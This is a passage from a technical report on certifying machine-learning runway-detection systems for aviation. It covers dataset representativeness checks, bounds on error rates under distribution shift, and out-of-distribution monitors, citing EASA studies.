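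Passing such a test is weak evidence. With 10,000 independent approaches, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level rejects the dataset only if the largest difference exceeds about 1.4 percentage points. A dataset with no approaches in the lowest 1% of sun angles differs by about one point and could easily pass. With a million approaches, the threshold falls to 0.14 points, and datasets with harmless differences begin to fail. The team therefore has to decide in advance how large a difference matters. EASA similarly advises choosing methods in advance, to avoid confirmation bias and justification after the fact.

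Tests of single parameters also do not check combinations. Suppose that dusk and wet runways each occur on 20% of approaches, both in service and in the dataset. In service they coincide on 4% of approaches, but in the dataset they never do. Both parameters pass their tests, even though the network has not been exposed to a wet runway at dusk. EASA says such parameters may be too shallow to describe images, because nobody can codify every background.

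### Projections, entropy and similarity

Other methods work on the images directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most, and each example can then be plotted along the first two or three. EASA expects the points of a complete dataset to fill the plot evenly and treats clusters or empty areas as possible signs of a gap. However, a dataset that samples conditions in proportion to how often they occur in service ought to cluster, because some conditions are more common than others. EASA reports that even the ACAS Xu tables, which are complete by construction, produced a plot with regular patterns and a strong imbalance.

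PCA also discards most of the information in an image. A displaced threshold marking alters only a few dozen pixels and may not visibly affect the plot, which may be dominated by background changes that alter thousands.

The MLEAP researchers applied PCA to photographs of dents and lightning strikes on aircraft. They had 37 lightning-strike photographs, 28 of them for training. Some of the strikes formed a tight cluster and others were scattered thinly across the plot. The researchers couldn't tell whether strikes really vary so little or whether the data covered them poorly. They then added 20 altered copies of each strike and five of each dent. EASA's MLEAP report describes much better coverage for the strikes, but the pattern of the dents changed so much that the copies may have made the dent data less representative.

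A second method, neuron coverage, cast doubt on the improvement. It records which units in a trained network respond strongly to the data. Coverage hardly changed when the researchers added the copies, and EASA concluded that the network had not learned from them. Copies can fill a plot without adding any new lightning strikes. The MLEAP report also treats neuron coverage on the lightning-strike test set as a hint of good representativeness, but that set contained only three photographs. A network that made no errors on three independent images could still have an error rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

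Entropy measures how varied a set of values is. If p(i) is the share of an image's pixels with brightness i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

The MLEAP researchers looked for types of damage whose images had unusual entropy, because those types might need more examples. A uniform grey image has zero entropy, and the photographs averaged about 7 bits. The researchers judged the images simple by comparing this average with theoretical maxima of 19.6 and 23.9 bits, calculated from the number of pixels. If they measured 256 levels of brightness, however, the maximum is 8 bits and the images are close to it. Either way, the measure ignores where the pixels are, so scrambling a runway photograph into noise leaves its entropy unchanged.

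Similarity measures compare two datasets, usually through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network produces to summarize each example. A team could check whether every test image has a close neighbour in the training set. In the MLEAP project, researchers tried four speech embeddings, none of which captured meaning, and didn't apply the method to any aviation data. The method also compares the datasets only with each other, so training and test images from the same 20 airports will match closely, however different the airports in service are. Standard data-cleaning software has the same limitation. It found that 7.7% of the training photographs of dents and 6.7% of the test photographs were blurry, which shows that the two sets are similar but not how often an inspector's photographs are blurry.

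### The distribution discriminator

The first CoDANN report proposed a general way to judge any of these methods. As EASA summarizes it, a distribution discriminator is a function D that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. D has to meet two requirements:

1. It gives a high probability for datasets that do come from the distribution.
2. It gives a low probability for datasets that don't.

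The framework does not specify how D works. It is attractive because the team can test D with unlabelled images, which are much cheaper than labelled ones.

One way to build D is to train a second network to tell development images from service images. If it is right only half the time on new images, it has found no difference. Because the second network works from the pixels, this method can detect features that nobody thought to list, but it is not very sensitive to rare ones. If the dataset matches service except that it lacks a condition found on 1% of approaches, even the best possible discriminator would be right only about 50.5% of the time. It would take roughly 27,000 independent images to distinguish that from guessing. A discriminator designed to detect images that occur only in service would do better, but the service sample would still have to contain some.

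The second requirement is harder to verify than the first. The team can supply datasets from night flights, other cameras or other countries and confirm that D rejects them. It can't supply examples of a difference it hasn't thought of, so these tests don't establish that D has a low probability of accepting every other unrepresentative dataset. D also needs a sample from the intended distribution. If the team already had a large random sample from service, it could label that sample and use it as the test set.

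### What the MLEAP project concluded

The project began with a wide search. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023) lists more than 80 sources and more than 60 methods, of which the researchers selected 20 for testing. Few of the sources dealt with high-dimensional data such as images.

The most revealing results came from a checklist that requires hardly any software. The researchers adapted it from one by the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, and used it to check whether the data resemble the population that the system will serve. In the air traffic recordings, women made 5.6% of the pilots' transmissions, close to their share of about 5% of pilots worldwide. They made 49.5% of the controllers' transmissions, although only about 20% of controllers are women. The researchers scored this as inadequate. The overrepresentation may be an advantage for training,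 and weights can correct it when measuring performance, by counting each recording of a female controller about 0.4 times. The researchers found no reference figures for accents, so they had nothing to derive weights from.

Researchers misapplied the same checklist to ACAS Xu. They were not air traffic specialists, and they classed distances above 2,000 feet as safe, which put 95% of the table in the safe class. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 500 feet per second each would close that distance in two seconds. EASA's MLEAP report calls the result a "glaring error" in applying the method and keeps it to show that experts have to define the classes. For several parameters, the researchers also took the ambiguous "uniformly" in EASA's guidance to mean evenly spread, and assumed that such a dataset would be representative because no situation was more plausible than another.

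They conclude that assessment has to proceed case by case and usually needs extensive expert work. No method they tested measured completeness or representativeness directly. They recommend combining several methods, some applied before training and some after, and suggest that applicants document which methods they used and why, so that experts can review the choice. EASA repeats the point about expert judgement in the guidance for DM-07.

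This is sensible advice for building a dataset, but it leaves a gap in a statistical argument. An expert can notice that a dataset has no wet runways, but can't credibly state that the conditions everyone overlooked make up less than 10⁻⁵ of service. Neither ε nor δ accounts for those overlooked conditions.

### Filling gaps with synthetic images

EASA allows applicants to fill gaps in their data with altered or synthetic images. A simulator can produce images of low sun over snow, for example, and the conformal prediction study of runway detection used detectors trained entirely on synthetic images. But synthetic images cover a cell only if the network behaves the same way on them as on real images.

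To measure how the network's error rate differs between real and synthetic images, the team can render a match for each real photograph, showing the same runway from the same position in the same light, and run the network on both. Suppose that, in 1,000 independent pairs, the network errs on only the real image in 12 pairs, only the synthetic image in four, and both images in three. The error rate is then 1.5% on real images and 0.7% on synthetic ones, a gap of 0.8 percentage points with a 95% interval from about zero to 1.6.

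That interval is far too wide for a target of 10⁻⁵. The individual pairs are more worrying than the gap, because 12 of the 15 errors on real images did not occur on the matching synthetic images. Even if the two error rates had been equal, the network might have been failing on different scenes. The measurement also covers only conditions for which the team has real photographs, and the team most needs the simulator for conditions it hasn't photographed.

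### Features that nobody listed

A river with two bridges misled Daedalean's prototype in flight, and few experts would have listed that feature in an ODD table beforehand. Cell counts and tests of single parameters can't detect such an omission, because they use only the parameters in the table. Projections, similarity measures and discriminators might detect it, but only if the service sample contains the feature. If a feature appears on one approach in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 randomly chosen approaches for a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

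Many unlisted features are specific to a place, such as the surrounding terrain, worn paint or a road parallel to the runway. The team can test for their effects without identifying them by running the network at airports that contributed nothing to its development. Such a test is meant to expose cases like the runway in the Daedalean study where the errors were consistently biased. The sample size is the number of airports, no matter how many approaches the team flies at each. If the network performs acceptably at all 20 randomly chosen new airports, it could still perform unacceptably at up to 14% of airports, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take acceptable performance at about 300 airports, chosen at random from all those where customers will land rather than from those nearest the developer's base.

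## What happens to a bound when service differs from the data

Checks on a dataset can reveal a mismatch with service but can't rule one out. The runway team therefore needs to know how wrong a mismatch can make a bound, and what information about service it would need to correct for the mismatch.

### What the standard bounds assume

Cima and colleagues write that a fit between the input data and the development distribution is "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. This prerequisite combines several assumptions, and ordinary airline operations can break each of them.

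| Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|
| The data and service have the same distribution | The airline opens a route to an airport unlike any in the data |
| The examples are independent | Approaches to one runway share its markings, terrain and weather |
| The distribution stays the same over time | Seasons change the light and the ground, lenses get scratched, camera sensors age |
| The labels are correct | Annotators mark the start of the pavement instead of the landing threshold |
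| The network's outputs don't affect its later inputs | The network steers the aircraft, and so changes what the camera sees next |

Safety engineers in other industries rely on similar assumptions. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) quotes them from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The paper studies nuclear protection systems, which have two advantages that the runway network lacks. They reset after every shutdown, so one test can't affect the next, and every simulated incident should cause a shutdown, so testers know the right answer.

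The last assumption in the table matters if the network controls the aircraft. Suppose the team tests it on approaches that pilots flew, nearly all of them close to the centre line. When the network steers, one error can move the aircraft off the centre line, where the camera views the runway from an angle that is rare in the data. In the worst case, the network then errs on every remaining image. With 900 images per approach and an error rate of 10⁻⁶ per image, the expected number of errors per approach is 0.0009 when a pilot flies, but could reach 0.4 when the network steers. This effect can't show up in an airline trial in which the network controls nothing, because the pilots keep the aircraft where the network works well.

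Under objective SA-01, EASA asks applicants to allow for the generalization gap by adding margins to their performance requirements. Those margins cover an unlucky sample but not a difference between the distribution of the data and the distribution met in service. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the standard bound fails across two distributions because Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Applicants therefore need a further allowance, whose size depends on how they measure the difference between the distributions.

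### Adding the distance between the distributions

Let P be the distribution of the data, Q the operating distribution, and A the set of all images on which the network errs. The error rate is P(A) on the data and Q(A) in service, so

Q(A) = P(A) + [Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, state a version with a distance twice as large. They add a term for images whose correct answer differs between the two sources, which would happen if annotators in a new region followed another convention.

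Suppose low sun accounts for 1% of approaches in the data and 4% in service, while clear light falls from 90% to 87%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then 0.03. If a test has shown an error rate of at most 10⁻⁵ on the data's distribution, adding the distance gives a bound of 3.001% for service.

A bound can support an error rate of 10⁻⁵ in service only if the distance is below 10⁻⁵, even if the network never errs on the data. Checking the distance takes far more data than testing the network. If haze makes up 9% of the data, confirming that its share of service is within 10⁻⁵ of 9% takes about 3 billion independent approaches, compared with 300,000 for an error-free test of the network. Haze is only one condition, whereas the distance covers every possible set of images. Ben-David and colleagues note that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the distance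 for arbitrary distributions. A camera almost never takes exactly the same photograph twice, so two samples from one source have no more images in common than samples from two entirely different sources.

The distance can also be large when nothing important has changed. If a new camera makes every image slightly greener than any in the data, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, though the network may work as well as before. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) says total variation tends to be very large. According to *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020), this is because total variation allows the errors to form any set, while a real family of models may be able to err only in certain patterns.

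### Multiplying by the largest change in frequency

The low-sun bound of 3% is too pessimistic for another reason. A network that failed on most low-sun approaches would also have failed the original test, since 1% of the test approaches had low sun. A bound based on ratios takes this into account. Divide service into conditions, and let p be a condition's share of the data, q its share of service and e the network's error rate in it. If no condition is more than B times as common in service as in the data, then

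E_service = Σ q × e ≤ B × Σ p × e = B × E_data

In the low-sun example B is 4, so an error-rate limit of 10⁻⁵ on the data becomes 4 × 10⁻⁵ in service. If the team can say only that no condition is more than 100 times as common in service as in the data, the error rate in service could be 100 times as high. To support a limit of 10⁻⁵ in service, the team would then have to show a limit of 10⁻⁷ on the data, which takes about 30 million independent approaches without an error.

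Bishop and Povyakalo derive the corresponding limit for a test without failures, where n is the number of tests in each condition:

E_service ≤ ln(1/δ) × (the largest value of q/n)

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests divided among five classes, which gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class. If that class made up 10.2% of cases in service, the limit would be 51 times as high, or 5.1%, though an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests in that class alone lowers the limit to 0.22%, and adding 300 in every class restores the original 0.1%.

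The runway team can protect its bound against changes in the mix of conditions by testing each condition separately. With 3,000 error-free approaches each in clear light, haze and low sun, the bound on its error rate is 0.1% for any mixture of the three, so the team doesn't need to know how often each occurs. A bound of 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 error-free approaches in each condition.

However, the team has to know every condition that matters, and its tests within each condition must resemble service. Dividing the conditions into smaller classes makes the tests more representative but leaves fewer in each class. Reweighting individual images instead of broad classes has the same difficulty. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), such estimates have large variance and don't work where the data fail to cover service, which is typical of high-dimensional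 inputs.

### When the data omit a condition

If a condition never occurs in the source of the data, B is infinite. The team then has to assume that the network always fails in that condition, and add the fraction of service spent in it to the bound.

Suppose one flight in 100,000 lands on a runway where ploughs have cleared only a narrow strip of snow, and the network always mistakes the strip for the full width. This condition alone contributes 10⁻⁵ failures per flight. If flights last an hour and the failure condition is major, that is the entire allowance. The chance that 100,000 randomly sampled flights include no such landing is

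(1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

The ordinary test-set bound allows for a random sample that misses snow-ploughed runways by chance. With 100,000 flights and no errors, its upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the 10⁻⁵ that those runways contribute. The bound does not allow for a team collecting all its data in summer. Even a billion summer flights would include no ploughed runways, and the calculated limit would keep falling as the team added flights, while the true failure rate stayed at 10⁻⁵ or above.

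The same risk is harder to find in full when it is spread over more conditions. If ten conditions each occur on one flight in a million and always cause failure, together they also contribute 10⁻⁵. The chance of sampling none of them in 100,000 flights is again 37%, but the chance of sampling all ten is less than one in 10 billion. A team that finds and corrects one of them removes only a tenth of the risk.

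### Domain adaptation bounds

Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one source and work on another. Ben-David and colleagues replace total variation with a divergence, d, that considers only the errors a given family of networks can make. For any two networks in the family, they compare how often the two disagree on development images with how often they disagree on service images. The divergence is twice the largest difference over all pairs. Their bound is

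E_service ≤ E_data + d/2 + λ

where λ is the lowest sum of the two error rates, on the data and in service, that any one network in the family can achieve.

The proof compares the team's network with this best network. In service, the team's network errs only where it disagrees with the best network or where the best network also errs. The rate of disagreement in service is at most d/2 higher than on the data. On the data, the two disagree only where at least one of them errs. Adding these rates gives the bound.

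The team can estimate d from unlabelled images, which aircraft can collect cheaply, but the estimate needs an allowance for sampling error. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, reducing that allowance to one percentage point takes about 10 trillion images from each source. The team would also have to find the pair of networks that gives the largest difference, and that search is intractable for most useful families. An approximate search may miss that pair and underestimate d.

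The other term, λ, can't be measured without labelled images from service. Pilots recognize runways at unfamiliar airports, so some network could plausibly do well on both sources, but it is much harder to argue that its two error rates add up to less than 10⁻⁵. A team with enough labelled service images to show this could test its own network on them instead.

A better learning method can't remove these terms. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) consider a learner with labelled development data and unlabelled service data, under three assumptions: d is small, λ is small, and each input has the same correct answer in both sources (covariate shift). Covariate shift plus only one of the others doesn't guarantee a low error rate in service. For any learning method, they construct a case in which the error rate in service is at least 50% with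 a probability of at least one half.

In their simplest example, inputs lie along a line. The development data are the odd-numbered points, where the answer is always "no", and the service inputs are the even-numbered points, where it is always "yes". The points are so close together that simple classifiers can't tell the two sources apart. The covariate shift assumption holds because no point belongs to both sources, yet a classifier trained on the development data is wrong almost everywhere in service. The assumption is similarly weak for photographs, because the same image hardly ever occurs in both sources.

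They also give two problems that look alike in both their development data and their unlabelled service data. Reweighting the development data before training lowers the service error rate from 100% to nearly zero in one problem and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. Without labels from service, the team can't tell which problem it has.

Other approaches need their own assumptions. Some developers train a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in the data and in service, but Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, show by counterexample that this doesn't ensure a low error rate in service, even when the error rate on the data is low. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) avoids λ by assuming that the true answers are not a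 worst case chosen to contradict the trained network. That may well be reasonable for runways, but an applicant would have to justify it at the level of one error in 100,000. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) derives a bound that covers changes in both the inputs and the correct answers. Users can estimate this bound from samples, but estimating a change in the correct answers again takes labelled service data.

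### Bounds over a set of distributions

Distributionally robust bounds cover a set of distributions rather than one. The team chooses a measure of distance and a radius, then calculates the highest error rate under any distribution within that radius of the data. With total variation as the distance, this rate is the error rate on the data plus the radius.

With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case for a small error rate is very sensitive to the radius. The rise in low sun from 1% to 4% corresponds to a divergence of about 0.026. If the team sets the radius at 0.026 to include this change, an error rate of 10⁻⁵ on the data becomes a worst case of about 0.5%. Keeping the worst case below 2 × 10⁻⁵ would require a radius below about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which would exclude even a much smaller change in the weather. The applicant has to justify the radius from knowledge of future operations,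 because it can't be derived mathematically.

Credal learning theory tries to infer the set from evidence. A credal set is a closed set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) builds one from several training sets, each with its own distribution. The runway team could use one training set per airport or season. To allow for the unexpected, the team could include every mixture of 99% a fitted model and 1% any distribution.

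Their simplest bound applies to a finite family that contains a network with no errors. It starts from a limit, ε*, for the distribution that produced the sample. For any other distribution in the set, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_service ≤ ε* + η

where η is the largest total variation distance between any two members. The 1% allowance for the unexpected makes η at least 0.01. To support 10⁻⁵, the team would have to reduce the allowance to less than 10⁻⁵, and so know in advance that all unforeseen conditions together affect fewer than one approach in 100,000.

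The credal set can make ε* lower than the ordinary finite-set bound, because ε* counts only networks that perform badly under the set's extreme members. But Caprio and colleagues assume that the new distribution lies in the set and leave guaranteeing this to future work. They also derive a bound for a distribution that changes partway through the sample. That bound uses a newly trained network after the change, so it doesn't cover a frozen network.

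In *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, Cuzzolin (2024) sketches a related bound and explains why the classical proof doesn't carry over directly. That proof needs a network that makes no errors on the training data. With a credal set, a network can be perfect under one distribution and still err under the one that produced the data. Cuzzolin considers assuming either that the data came from the distribution under which the network is perfect, or that every distribution in the set has its own perfect network. It is hard to see how an applicant could establish either assumption for runway images.

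### What service data can show, and how late

Once aircraft are in service, applicants can check their assumptions against recorded data. Under objective SA-02, EASA asks them to identify the data they need to record, including data for assessing possible distribution shift. Under SA-03, they define metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance "to guarantee that design assumptions hold". Monitoring can't guarantee this, because it detects a broken assumption only after conditions have begun to change.

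Detection time depends on what the team measures. The table assumes 100 aircraft, each making eight approaches a day. The first two rows are based on a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, and the others show the average wait for a first error.

| Change in service | Evidence | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun rises from 1% to 4% of approaches | Sun's position | Less than a day |
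| Low sun rises from 1% to 1.1% | Sun's position | 16 weeks |
| Error rate rises to 10⁻⁴ per approach | First error | 12 days |
| Error rate rises to 10⁻⁶ | First error | 3.4 years |
| Error rate rises to 10⁻⁸ | First error | 340 years |

Changes in the inputs are the more useful warning because detecting them requires no labels and they can appear before any failure. For example, an ageing camera may blur every image slightly, and the average blur can reveal this within a few flights. But sixteen weeks is long enough for the season to change the amount of low sun, so the team has to compare each period with the same part of an earlier year. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Testing 50 parameters every week at the 5% level would produce about 130 a year even if nothing changed. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

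Waiting for errors is slow, and the first evidence may be the failure the requirement was meant to prevent. The airline also has to recognize an error when it occurs, for example by comparing the network's output with positions from satellite navigation.

Service data can still support a stronger argument than development data. About a year of error-free, independent approaches by the 100 aircraft would again support a limit of 10⁻⁵, and this limit doesn't depend on whether the development data matched service. The team then only has to assume that the next year will resemble the last, which is easier to defend if routes, cameras and procedures stay the same.

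In *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, Condurache argues that developers of highly variable applications should collect data throughout the product's life, concentrating on cases where the model performs poorly. Those cases help train the next version, but the bound still requires a separate random sample of approaches.

An airline usually knows about a new destination in advance. It could run the network there without using its output until about 300 independent approaches had passed without an error, which would limit the error rate at that airport to 1% at 95% confidence. If the network steers the aircraft, this limit would apply only to approaches that stay as close to the centre line as those the pilots flew.

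## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in flight

A generalization bound covers only images from the same source as the data used to calculate it. Developers can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor to stop other images from affecting the flight. The monitor scores how unusual each image is and rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold. If rejections continue, the system withdraws its guidance and passes control to a fallback, such as the pilot or an automatic go-around.

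In an autonomous landing, a working monitor replaces a catastrophic failure condition (wrong guidance without a warning) with a minor one (lost guidance with a warning). Under objective EXP-05, EASA asks for a system that can check whether its inputs stay within the boundaries where the network's performance is guaranteed, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". A monitor can check the range on every image, but detecting a change in distribution, such as low sun becoming more common, takes many flights.

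### Three different events

Engineers often use "out of distribution" for three events that can happen separately:

- The aircraft leaves the ODD. For example, visibility falls to four kilometres when the ODD requires five. The network may still place every corner correctly.
- The image is unlike the training data. The air is clear and every listed parameter is in range, but ploughs have cleared only a narrow strip of the runway.
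- The output is wrong. The image resembles thousands in the training set, and the network misplaces a corner anyway.

The bound accounts for wrong outputs on familiar images, because the test set contains such images, but not for errors on unfamiliar ones, even inside the ODD. A monitor that catches wrong outputs can make a landing safer, but it can't establish that the bound applies.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) identifies two kinds of weak region inside the ODD, those where the training data were missing or faulty and those where the model learned badly from the data it had. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, raises the less clear-cut case of new combinations of familiar conditions. For example, a network trained on wet runways at noon and dry ones at dusk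 may handle a wet runway at dusk well, even though its training data included none. Valentin suggests withholding random combinations from training, then testing the network on them.

Even a dataset made for the task may not match the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in LARD, a public collection of landing images, were inside an ODD for runway detection.

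### How the monitors work

The simplest monitors use other sensors to check the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD). Satellite positioning, attitude sensors and a clock show whether the approach angle, distance and height of the sun are within limits. Engineers can verify these checks like any other software, but they cover only the listed parameters.

**Confidence scores** come from the network's own output. A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score v, and the softmax function converts these scores into shares that add up to one:

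p_i = e^(v_i) / Σ e^(v_j), summed over all answers j

The monitor rejects an image if the network's confidence in its top-scoring class is below a threshold, such as 90%. If an image of a river with two bridges scores 6 for "runway" and 1 for "no runway", the network's confidence in "runway" is 99.3%, so the monitor accepts the image. The confidence depends only on the difference between the scores, and training did nothing to keep that difference small for unfamiliar rivers.

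**Distances in feature space** use values from inside the network, called features. The team runs the training images through the network and calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of their features. In flight, the monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance of each new image's features z:

D = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

This measures how far z is from the mean in standard deviations, allowing for features that vary together. A box monitor, which is simpler, stores the lowest and highest value of each feature for groups of training examples that the network got right. These ranges form a box for each group, and the monitor rejects any input that falls outside all the boxes.

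*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that confidence scores detect unconfident answers and feature distances detect atypical features, neither of which is the same as detecting unfamiliar inputs. A network trained only on familiar images usually can't learn which features would best distinguish unfamiliar ones, so some detection errors are irreducible.

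**Density models** learn how probability is spread over the training images, and the monitor rejects images with a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that models trained on photographs of common objects, such as dogs and trucks, gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of those objects. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images tend to receive higher densities. Fog simplifies an image, so a density monitor might rate a foggy approach as more normal than a clear one.

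*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes the explanation that typical images need not be where the density is highest. For example, in a standard normal distribution with 786,432 dimensions, one for each value in a 512 by 512 pixel colour image, the density is highest at the centre, but practically every sample lies about 887 standard deviations away. The typicality test therefore also rejects images whose density is unusually high. It detected several of the difficult cases, but an unfamiliar image with an ordinary density would still pass.

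**Reconstruction error** is the difference between an image and the copy made by an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The monitor rejects the image if this error is too large. An autoencoder trained on runways should rebuild other scenes badly, but it may rebuild a plain, foggy image well. The total error also hardly changes if the autoencoder fails to rebuild a displaced threshold marking, because the marking covers so few pixels.

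**Ensembles**, which Daedalean used to estimate uncertainty, can also serve as monitors. The system rejects images on which the networks' answers differ widely, but it misses images on which all the networks make the same mistake.

### What the second CoDANN report asks for

Cima and colleagues treat the monitor as part of the statistical argument. The argument requires both the development data and the images received in flight to be independent samples from the operating distribution, so developers have to check both. Because images have so many dimensions, Cima and colleagues suggest reducing each image to a few numbers and testing those.

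A failed test on the reduced data shows that the images have the wrong distribution too, but a pass is weaker evidence because the images may differ in something that the reduction discarded. When the reduction uses explicit parameters such as altitude and time of day, developers know what distribution to expect. An autoencoder learns its own summary of the images, and developers will find it hard to work out what distribution that summary should have, though they can measure how much it loses from the reconstruction error on test images.

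The report also recommends monitoring properties of the image itself, including brightness, contrast and entropy. It suggests calculating these for separate parts of the image as well if the system looks for other aircraft, because a black helicopter against a dark background may be almost invisible even when the whole image has normal contrast. Cima and colleagues warn that correcting an image can hide a problem, because brightening a very dark image brings its brightness into range but doesn't restore the missing detail.

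They ask developers to quantify "the residual probability of out-of-distribution data" that the monitor fails to detect, but they set no permitted miss rate. They also say the monitor needs a statistical analysis similar to the network's.

### How rarely the monitor may miss

Let q be the probability that a flight meets conditions outside the domain that the development data represent, and m the probability that the monitor misses them. If the network fails whenever the monitor misses, then

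risk per flight ≤ undetected errors inside the domain + q × m

The team can bound the first term by freezing the network and the monitor, running them together on an ordinary test set, and counting the network's errors on inputs the monitor accepts.

Suppose one flight in 1,000 leaves the domain and the target is 10⁻⁷ per flight. Even if the network never erred inside the domain, the miss rate m would have to be below 10⁻⁴. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent unfamiliar cases without a miss. If errors inside the domain account for half the target, it takes about 60,000.

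A monitor reduces the amount of flying needed only if the team can create realistic unfamiliar cases on purpose. If such cases occur on one flight in 1,000, collecting 30,000 of them in service takes 30 million flights, as many as it takes to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ directly without a monitor. The airline with 100 aircraft would need about 103 years to fly that many.

The team also needs evidence for q. If 10 of 10,000 recorded flights left the domain, q could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, and m would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The records also include only the departures that someone recognized.

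Research benchmarks use much coarser measures. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists AUROC and FPR95 among the usual measures. FPR95 often means the false-alarm rate at a threshold that detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs. The miss rate at that threshold is 5%, 500 times the 10⁻⁴ allowed here. Some researchers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the miss rate. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one. It summarizes performance over all thresholds, including many that would be useless in an aircraft.

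### Measured rates on aviation images

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a network that locates runway corners. They described the network's internal values as combinations of 512 patterns, some of which respond to runway structure such as edges and threshold markings. The monitor classes an image as unusable by default, and each pattern it finds can only make the image more acceptable. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of the patterns.

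The unusable images were all crops that left out the four runway corners, and the monitor had learned from other crops of this kind. The result therefore measures how well it detects a missing runway, not unfamiliar images in general. To interpret 0.96 roughly, suppose the scores for usable and unusable images are normally distributed with equal spread. A threshold that detects 95% of unusable images would then reject about 20% of usable ones, and a threshold that misses only one unusable image in 10,000 would reject 89%.

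*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* compared three monitors on one runway detector. The monitor in the first table row checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. The image monitor checks brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges against the training data, and the box monitor uses features from just before the detector's output. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Under a strict measure of overlap, the detector erred on 20.2% of the images.

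| Monitor | Images rejected | Error rate on rejected images | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Boxes around features | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct answers. The error rate on accepted images fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The position and image monitors were little better at finding errors than random rejection. They are meant to enforce the domain rather than find errors, but each rejection still leaves the system with one fewer image. The study concludes that availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

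The image monitor did better when the researchers corrupted the images, although the results depended heavily on the type of corruption.

| Corruption | Detector errs | Monitor rejects | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 0.0% |
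| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% |

Under mild noise, the monitor rejected nearly every image, though the detector was still right on 68% of them. Frosted blur almost doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected hardly any more images than it did without the blur.

A flight test gave more encouraging results. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew a drone in place of an air taxi and used a neural network to search its camera images for mannequins, which stood in for people on the landing area. On six of the 12 flights, they deliberately exceeded the ODD's limits on altitude, speed or camera angle. In a random sample of 587 images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. When they kept only images inside the ODD, these figures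 rose to 87% and 96%. Checking a few flight parameters helped, but the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD.

On the last flight, Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a blurred sensor. The highest edge score with the tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1, so one threshold could separate the two groups. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. However, this was a single flight with one kind of blur. If the flight counts as one independent case, then at 95% confidence the miss rate could be as high as 95%.

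### The cost of false alarms

If every withdrawal of guidance counts as a minor failure condition, the permitted frequency is about 10⁻³ per flight hour. At one approach per hour, the system may withdraw guidance on only about one approach in 1,000. If flights leave the domain as often as in the example above, correct withdrawals alone would use up that allowance, leaving no room for false alarms.

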